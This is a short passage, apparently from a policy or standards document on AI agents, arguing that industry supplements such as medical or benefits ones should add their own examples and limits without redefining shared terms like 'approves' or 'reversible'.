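Each industry will also need a supplement with its own examples and limits. *Agent Reliability Profiles* lists 52 possible uses of agents in finance alone, and few of them would be useful examples for a hospital or a school. A benefits supplement could add an entry for how people appeal decisions, and a medical one could explain what "reversible" means for a dose a patient has already taken. But a supplement shouldn't redefine shared terms such as "approves", or the same entry would mean different things in a hospital and a bank.
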